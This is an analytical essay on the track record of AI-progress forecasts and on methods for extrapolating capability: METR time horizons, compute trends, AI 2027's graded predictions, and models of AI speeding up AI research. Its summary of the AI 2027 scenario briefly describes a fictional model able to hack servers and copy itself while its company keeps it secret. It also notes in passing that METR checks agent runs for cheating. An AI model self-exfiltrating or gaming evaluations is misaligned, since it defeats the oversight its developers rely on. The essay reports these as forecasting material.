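| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This group predicted benchmark results far more accurately than the 2022 forecasters did. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of several, and had seen two more years of progress in language models.

The forecasters did worst on revenue, partly because their starting figure was out of date. It included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the year-end total would give about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

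Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Three of these questions could be scored, and the answer to all three was yes. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy. Their Brier score is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on every question. Many respondents had doubted that AI could help novices much with biological weapons. The answers also depended on how OpenAI would choose to label its own product, which can't be predicted from capability trends.

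Cotra also took part and came third. In Planned Obsolescence she reported that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion. She noted that this is the opposite of the conventional wisdom, which holds that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### Two earlier scenarios

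In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast in the form of a year-by-year story. Collier (2026) reviewed the forecast with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then several models checking one another's work, and finally AI assistants in 2026. All of these arrived at about the time he predicted. He also predicted that the US would restrict chip sales to China in 2024, but the restrictions came in 2022.

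Kokotajlo's worst miss was a political forecast that widespread AI propaganda and censorship would split Americans by 2026 into groups using entirely separate technology. He concedes that he was probably wrong, although he says nobody outside the platforms can measure how much AI-written propaganda there is. He also expected chip factories to be built faster and agents to be trained on video games, but developers used coding, mathematics and web research. Collier took the chip factory error as a sign that Kokotajlo expects physical things to happen too quickly. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had forecast no self-driving cars and had set the number of chatbot users too low, at hundreds of millions.

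Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected computing power and algorithms each to improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold a year together, which is close to the 10.7-fold growth in the Bio Anchors retrospective. Investment in data centres has exceeded his projections, but revenue was behind them. He expected revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and a writer at the newsletter Second Thoughts estimated OpenAI and Anthropic's combined rate at about $60 billion that spring.

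He was most clearly wrong about openly released models, which he expected to fade as American companies guarded their methods. Chinese developers have released open models that trail the best American ones by months. This matters for his wider argument that the US should lock down its laboratories to keep a lasting lead. His central forecasts, AGI by 2027 and a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, have not yet reached their deadlines.

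### AI 2027 and its grades

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which in late 2025 trains a model that is especially good at AI research. In early 2026 AI automates much of the company's coding, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government brings its own AI projects together. By January 2027 OpenBrain has a model that could hack into servers and copy itself, and it keeps that model secret. AI takes over all the coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year.

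The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity a "pace multiplier", which is its actual rate of progress divided by its rate in the scenario, so 0.5 means half as fast. The graders average the multipliers and stretch the rest of the scenario's timetable to match. In February 2026 the average was about 0.65. At that pace, events the scenario places at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication, would come 32 months after publication (21 / 0.65), in late 2027. Events it places at the end of 2027 would come in mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and allowing for that gave them mid-2028 to mid-2030.

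The average covers very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. Progress on task length was either on schedule or a third slower than forecast, depending on which of two curves counts as the prediction. There are two curves because the original graph contained an error.

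The lowest multiplier, 17%, was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. In replies to Second Thoughts, the authors attributed this mostly to having lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. They thought uplift was rising about as fast as they had expected, but from a lower starting point. Nobody observes uplift directly, and the evidence on it conflicts. In a METR trial, software developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, whereas Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. The scenario puts research uplift at 1.9 by the end of 2026, which is close to Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 1.7 in November, if the two figures are comparable.

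By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% as its working figure. Some of that increase comes from changes in method. The graders had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They had also split uplift into separate public and internal estimates. Even in February, averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, so the choice of average changes the result as much as six months of events did. The graders had a sensible reason for averaging by category, since seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important.

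The story's early-2026 chapter on automated coding was accurate. The Chinese government has not, as far as the authors know, merged the country's AI projects, and their biggest numerical error was on public attention to AI. Other events came sooner than in the story. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had expected slower progress than the authors, notes in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic in July 2025, while the scenario has such contracts in early 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic limited a model with exceptional hacking ability to about 40 organisations, nine months before OpenBrain does something loosely similar in the story, though OpenBrain hides its model and Anthropic announced its own. FutureSearch admits that it couldn't count how many details of the story came true, and anyone who compares a scenario with the news will notice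 the resemblances first.

### What came early and what came late

| Kind of claim | Compared with the forecasts | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and task length | Usually higher | SWE-bench Verified in 2025 |
| AI companies' revenue | Higher, by up to a factor of two | Aschenbrenner's $100 billion |
| Speed-up of AI research | Behind at first, nearly on schedule by late 2026 | All figures are estimates |
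| Politics | Mixed: chip controls and military contracts early, Chinese centralisation and AI propaganda late or absent | |
| Public concern | Lower each time | Use of chatbots was higher |

Capability and revenue were both growing exponentially, and forecasters tended to assume that growth would slow or stay at an older, lower rate. Political events have no similar trend to extrapolate, because they depend on decisions by a few governments and companies. A forecaster can be right about the pressure on those governments and companies and still be wrong about how they respond.

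Wise's finding that people predict technology better than its effects is only partly true of AI forecasts. Forecasters underestimated revenue, an effect of the technology, by more than they missed most benchmarks. The finding applies better to effects that depend on opinion or government.

The public-concern result may reflect the poll question more than how concerned the public is. Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, so its poll misses someone who worries a lot about AI but more about prices. Cotra would rather track where AI ranks among people's concerns, and the AI Futures Project wonders whether it picked the wrong measure.

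The annual State of AI Report (2026), which offers a longer record, makes about ten forecasts for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a score of 57% with half credit for the partial ones. In the report's analysis of its 2018–2024 editions, forecasts about industry scored 75% and research 63%, while geopolitics and investment each scored 38%. This fits the pattern above, but geopolitics had only four forecasts, and turning one miss into a hit would have brought it level with research. The report finds that its misses were more often about timing than direction. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the US–China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022.

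### From one-year scores to 2040

Most of these forecasters graded themselves. When they publish the original wording and their reasons for each grade, as the State of AI Report's writers do, others can object, but graders can still disagree. One forecast was that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%. The AI Futures Project found progress "surprisingly slow", with Claude Opus 4.1 at 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reviewer, listed the same model at 80%, noted that a newer one had reached 82% by late September, and called the forecast remarkably close. Because the predicted gain was only 13 points, a small difference in the score is a large share of it.

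There is also a selection effect. People reread *What 2026 Looks Like* because so much of it came true, and nobody has compiled the 2021 scenarios that failed.

Accuracy on short-range forecasts is also weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks to humanity by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's benchmark results can still disagree about how much benchmarks matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades.

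*AI 2027* has the same problem. One reader of Second Thoughts said it combines two stories, with trends continuing as usual until early 2027 and then breaking suddenly, and argued that forecasting the first correctly is no evidence for the second. Lifland thinks careful observers can find evidence about the second before it happens, for instance in how uplift changes. He is probably right that uplift matters most, but it is also the least well measured quantity.

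Long-range forecasts have meanwhile shifted a lot in response to short-term news. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how expected dates moved earlier after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then in the second half of 2025 became even later than they had been before the release. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates for automated coding later during 2025, then moved them about a year and a half earlier in the spring of 2026.

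The gap between the published pace multipliers can by itself move an event in a projection to 2040 by more than three years. Suppose a scenario written in December 2026 puts an event at the end of 2034, eight years ahead. At 90% of the scenario's pace it would happen in late 2035, and at 65% in early 2039. Forecasters who stretch their stages this way should carry the whole range through to later stages. They should also stop using the multiplier once AI takes over AI research, because all measurements of it so far predate that point.

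## Extrapolating capability from compute, benchmarks and task length

Forecasters extrapolate AI progress from trends in inputs, such as money, chips, electricity and better algorithms, or in outputs, such as benchmark scores and the length of tasks that models complete. Outputs are closer to what a staged projection describes, but inputs help explain why a trend might end.

### Compute, money, power and algorithms

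Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, called compute. The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the calculations each dollar buys. Companies also need factories that can make enough chips and power plants that can supply the electricity to run those chips. Better algorithms reach the same result with less compute, so Cotra's Bio Anchors projects effective compute, which accounts for these improvements, instead of compute alone.

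The Bio Anchors retrospective gives growth rates of 10.7-fold a year for effective compute and about threefold for algorithms, which implies that compute itself grew about 3.6-fold a year. If this continued, the largest training runs at the end of 2030 would use nearly 170 times as much compute as today's.

Companies can't increase spending fast enough to sustain that rate through 2040. Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion today and a dollar buys twice as many calculations every two years. The cost of the largest run would then have to grow about 2.5-fold each year. It would reach $42 billion at the end of 2030, which a large company could conceivably pay, and $1 trillion during 2034. By the end of 2040 it would be about $480 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. If the largest run cost $10 billion today instead, it would reach each of these amounts only two and a half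 years earlier.

Chips and power could become limits sooner, because factories and power plants take years to build however much a company will pay. When the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027 in February 2026, it already expected growth in computing power to slow. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to forecast. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments that use compute, so slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too, unless AI doing research made up the difference.

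Some gains can also happen only once. Since 2024 developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training budget to 50% has increased it 50-fold, and can't do so again without a much bigger budget.

Delays can also make the trend misleading. In November 2026 METR published an analysis of an acceleration in how well OpenAI's models predict text, the skill they learn in pretraining, the first phase of training. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of research at once. The commenter treats this mundane account as the default explanation but does not claim it is certain. If it is right, anyone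 who extended the recent slope would mistake a catch-up for a permanent rate.

### How METR measures task length

Forecasters now extrapolate METR's time horizon more often than any other output trend. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. The staff collect self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If they have no reliable timings for a task, they use an expert's estimate or the time someone took when testing it. Each AI agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

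Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. In simplified form, the probability that the model completes a task is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, which works out as h / 4^(1/k). If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If k is 0.6, its 80% horizon is only about 1.6 hours.

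METR plots the time horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot, and the slope of the best-fitting line gives the doubling time. In 2025 METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and found the exponential fitted much better than either.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often read it as the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR likens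 its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knows a project would often finish the same work faster.

### Why the estimated doubling time fell

METR's March 2025 paper estimated that time horizons doubled about every 7 months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task set, increasing it from 170 tasks to 228, and the usual estimate of the doubling time became 4.3 months. The estimate depends heavily on which models and tasks are included.

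| Models included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 196 days, using the original estimates for the oldest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| From 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 89 days (2.9 months) |

A doubling time of 196 days is 1.9 doublings per year, and one of 131 days is 2.8. Leaving out pre-2023 models accounts for a little over a third of that increase. The rest came from the new version, which lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The change from 7 months to 4.3 is therefore only partly evidence that AI progress sped up.

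*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It reanalyses the 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose almost as METR assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

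GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so the trend since 2023 includes the whole easy stretch. But that stretch can't explain the most recent growth, which was all above 30 minutes. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. That is 2.6 doublings in ten months, or about one every four months.

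Errors in the human timings affect the horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in those timings to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

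This makes sense because multiplying every human time by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave harder tasks to better professionals. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that without more data from METR.

### The limit at 16 hours

By early 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's long tasks. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. When a model rarely fails, the fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the task set, and a few results can move the crossing point a long way, so the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable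 with its current tasks.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

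Tasks will become harder to calibrate as they get longer. Having five people each complete a month-long task takes more than 800 hours of expert work, not counting failed attempts. METR will probably have to rely on estimated human times even more than it did in version 1.1, and errors in those estimates can change the slope of the trend.

### From 16 hours to a work-year

A simple extrapolation uses the formula

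h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of months since the start, and d is the doubling time in months. To find when the horizon reaches some target H, rearrange it as t = d × log₂(H/h₀). The table starts from 16 hours in April 2026, the top of the range that METR's old tasks could measure. It compares the November doubling time with the one from the 2025 paper.

| Target (50% success) | Doublings needed | d = 3.6 months | d = 7 months |
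|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 167 hours | 3.4 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work-year, 2,000 hours | 7.0 | May 2028 | May 2030 |

The two trends reach tasks of one work-month a year apart, and tasks of one work-year two years apart. The ratio between their projected task lengths doubles every 7.4 months. By the end of 2040, the slower trend gives a task of about 300,000 work-years and the faster one about 4 trillion. No person could assign or check a task of either length, so forecasters should stop extrapolating task length well before 2040 and describe later stages in other terms.

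The November result is an early test of the two trends. Seven months after April, the faster trend gives a horizon of 62 hours and the slower one 32. The result was "about a work week", or roughly 40 hours, which is closer to the slower trend. This is weak evidence against the 3.6-month figure, because METR had changed its tasks and the 40-hour value is imprecise. A 2.3-fold error in the starting horizon would be enough to reconcile either trend with 40 hours.

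Errors in the starting point also shift the later dates. A 2.3-fold error moves every date by more than four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by more than eight if it is 7 months. The 5.3-to-66-hour interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower.

A forecaster can estimate how the doubling time, d, depends on effective compute by assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the horizon by the same factor. Suppose d is 3.6 months while effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, and compute rose only 1.4-fold a year because chips became cheaper, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year and d would lengthen to 5.9 months. If growth in algorithmic efficiency also slowed to 50% a year, d would be about 11 months.

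The timing of such a slowdown matters more on the slower trend. If the task horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a work-year in 2028, perhaps before money or power becomes a serious limit. If it doubles every 7 months, it gets there in 2030, and an earlier slowdown would delay that until well into the 2030s.

### Capabilities indices

A forecaster who relies on time horizons alone depends on one set of tasks, mostly programming. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single score. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain that no single benchmark can track progress for long, because a weak model and a far weaker one can both score 0% on a hard benchmark. They use a statistical model to combine the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is an index of this kind.

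Epoch AI built a similar index for mathematics, which shows how results from different tests can be combined. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The software estimates all these values together. Two models that never took the same test can still appear on one scale if other models took both tests.

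The units of Epoch AI's mathematics scale are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale to match the ECI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 10 points is therefore half the distance between those two models, and a forecaster needs another assumption to say how much more work a model can do after that gain.

Indices are most useful for checking whether a change in one trend also shows up in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, measured how well each predicted the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best description was one straight line for older models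 and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. It also couldn't determine a precise growth rate, because several accelerating curves made about equally accurate predictions. Those predictions extended at most a year ahead, so the test can't show which curve to use for the 2030s.

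The frontier trend also combines several companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, separates the ECI trend by developer. The slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings should not be multiplied into a fourfold increase in the frontier's rate. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got large-scale reinforcement learning working later. If so, a forecaster should not expect a similar doubling every year or two. The competing explanation is that AI has started to speed up Anthropic's research, which would make further acceleration much more likely.

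### Work that a computer cannot score

METR's November update included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

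The models are improving on this work, though. The best designs a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", while those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". No one can yet convert this improvement into a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because people have to judge every result and the ratings have only a few levels.

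This is a serious problem for projecting the relationship between people and AGI, because many of the jobs and decisions in a projection, such as running a department or choosing a treatment with a patient, have no automatic score. METR had earlier found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests did. METR also warns that a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean AI can automate every job with an eight-hour day.

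### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies have begun to publish data on their own use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the work its researchers delegate to coding agents. The agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on the agents.

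A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of two hours or a little more. METR reported a horizon of a week for the best models, which is 15 to 20 times as long. Part of the difference must come from the tasks. OpenAI's researchers work on large existing systems and often know what they want without having written it down, while METR gives people and agents the same complete instructions.

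A single success rate shows the level of capability but not how fast it is growing. If a later report showed 70% on the same kind of task, the odds of success would have risen from 46:54 to 70:30, a factor of about 2.7. Under the logistic curve, the horizon would then have grown by a factor of 2.7^(1/k), which is about 1.5 doublings if k is 1 and 2.4 if k is 0.6. Dividing the months between the two reports by the number of doublings gives the doubling time, provided that researchers kept delegating similar work. If they gave better agents harder tasks, the true improvement would be larger than this estimate.

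The way OpenAI counts successes adds further uncertainty. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that the success charts in OpenAI's September edition left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November figure also excludes them, and they made up a fifth of all tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. In the September edition, people had also intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so forecasters have to specify whether success with help counts.

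Grendel1209 (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026) read OpenAI's November charts as showing that use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July and lines of code per person about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Experiments need compute as well as code, so faster coding alone may not produce many more of them.

### Naam's critique

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters should use this kind of company data instead of benchmark trends. He estimated METR-style horizons from ECI scores and compared them with horizons based on work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times too long for both companies. He also found that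 OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or AI 2027 implied.

He puts the 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The ratio of 133 is probably higher than the ratio of 33 mostly because it compares OpenAI's models with the best models from any company. The smaller ratio is the fairer measure of how far benchmarks overstate performance in practice.

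In an addendum, Naam answers three objections from his critics. The first is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. He converts his benchmark horizons from this index, so any error in the conversion carries into the ratios. But the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of 33 to remove the gap, and the success rates from OpenAI, which don't use the ECI, also suggest a large gap at 50%.

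The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain why the frontier is higher than OpenAI's results, but not the 33-fold gap, which is between comparable figures. Naam has little Anthropic data, and he complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment of how much AI speeds up research at the company.

The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, weakens his figures more. People at work assign jobs that nobody could complete as described, because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. If one task in five is impossible, no AI can reach 80% at any length, so its 80% horizon is zero. If 15% are impossible, the AI must succeed at about 94% of the rest, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With k = 1, that cuts the 80% horizon from a quarter of the 50% horizon to a sixteenth. A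 few impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap at 80%, and could also keep the 80% horizon low while the AI improved. The 50% horizon is affected much less, which may be why it shows a smaller gap.

Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizons as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. Starting from his own figure of 12 minutes in September 2026, the 80% horizon would need 9.7 doublings to reach a work-month and 13.3 to reach a work-year.

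| Target (80% success on delegated work) | d = 3.6 months | d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 167 hours | August 2029 | May 2032 |
| Work-year, 2,000 hours | September 2030 | June 2034 |

These dates are two to four years later than those from METR's 50% horizon, but well before 2040. The horizon would have to double more slowly than about once every 18 months to remain below a work-month until the end of 2040. Four months of data can't establish a rate that slow, especially if impossible tasks affect the measurement. Two or three more OpenAI reports with the same definitions would be better evidence, as would a count of the failed tasks that a person could have finished.

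## Modelling how AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolations of compute and task length usually assume a fixed growth rate. AI now does part of the work of improving AI, so the rate may change, and dates in the 2030s depend heavily on how it changes. Suppose that in December 2026 a milestone is ten years away at the 2024 pace of progress, but progress is running at twice that pace. If the pace stays there, the milestone arrives in December 2031. If the pace doubles every year, it arrives in early 2029. If the extra speed above the 2024 pace halves every year because the easy gains run out, it arrives in mid-2035.

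### The feedback equation

Economists often model research with an equation from Jones (1995), which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the training compute needed for a given capability. Then

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort, λ is how much extra effort helps, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If R stays constant, growth slows as A rises. Steady growth requires ever more research effort, and the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research.

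A higher A produces better AI, which adds to R and creates feedback. In the simplest case, AI does all the research and R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 7% less time than the last. If the first took four months, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years, though physical limits would stop the process before then. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last.

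At present AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much a more capable AI adds to research effort. They assume a return to research of 1, because efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Their figures imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 9% per point, based on AI engineers' reports of their own speed-up, so doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. In their formula, this feedback loop has a strength of about 0.6 and would need to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

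That result could easily change. Another estimate they list puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and the strength of the loop to 1.2. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the return. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising.

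A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a lot. As long as companies keep adding people and chips, a loop of constant strength s eventually multiplies the growth of A by 1/(1 − s), which is 2.5 when s is 0.6. So evidence that the pace of research has doubled does not show that it will keep rising.

Research effort also includes the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. One common assumption is that research effort equals labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times the labour produces 3.5 times the effort if compute stays fixed. The gain is smaller if labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily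 they substitute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their model gave divergent answers, so a forecaster still has to choose between them.

### A three-parameter forecast

The AI Futures Model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need, then forecasts when a company will have it. The original version based that requirement on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any does. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to time horizons: AI revenue and coding uplift, which measures only how much AI speeds up software engineers. The three methods gave similar dates, but they share the same forecast of effective compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

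The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also contains a simpler model that anyone can work by hand:

uplift after t months = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift and d is a doubling time. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the model doubles only the part above 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

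| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.6 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 8 months | 4.25 | June 2029 |
| Doubling time 12 months | 4.25 | November 2030 |
| Uplift today 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift at AC 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The result depends most on the doubling time, d, and least on the definition of AC, since raising the AC threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The simple model obscures the feedback by holding d constant, whereas the authors expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially.

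### Estimates of uplift

Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is a compromise between sources that disagree widely. The lowest figures, 1.04 to 1.2, come from a METR trial that compared developers' speed with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) warned that these figures were probably too low because more developers were refusing to join a study that might make them work without AI. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour and couldn't reliably time those who ran several agents at once.

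The highest uplift figure in the August update is 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in spring 2026. Kokotajlo's doubling time comes partly from the same surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If staff exaggerate uplift by a constant factor, the growth rate is still roughly right, although the level is wrong. If their enthusiasm for the tools has been growing, the growth rate is wrong too.

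People outside Anthropic have doubted the surveys. METR (2026), reviewing one in the company's February risk report, criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold uplift would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. The author thought this very unlikely.

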